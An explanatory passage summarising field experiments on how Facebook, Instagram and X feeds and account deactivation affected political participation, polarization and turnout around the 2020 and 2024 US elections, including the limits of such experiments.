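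*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and the rest to do so for one week. The longer break reduced political participation but had almost no effect on turnout. According to SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, the drop was mostly in posting about politics and signing petitions online. The longer break from Facebook may also have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

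Other experiments in the collaboration changed the feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some users the newest posts first instead of the posts chosen by the platforms' algorithms (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes among 23,377 users.

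More selective changes may have larger effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They then changed where these posts appeared in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, which altered how people felt about the other party. Changing people's feelings may not change whether they vote, however, and the deactivation experiment suggests that platforms can affect what people do online without affecting turnout.

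All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) points out that an algorithm may also influence people by rewarding certain posts, so that users write more of them. Switching one person to a different feed can't reveal that effect, because the person still reads posts by people whom the usual algorithm rewards.

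Influence between friends causes a similar problem. A user who saw no political advertisements in 2020 could still hear about the campaign from friends who did, which would make the two groups more alike. In the 2010 turnout experiment, comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't would have detected only 60,000 of the estimated 340,000 extra votes. Bond and colleagues estimated the rest using data on who was friends with whom.
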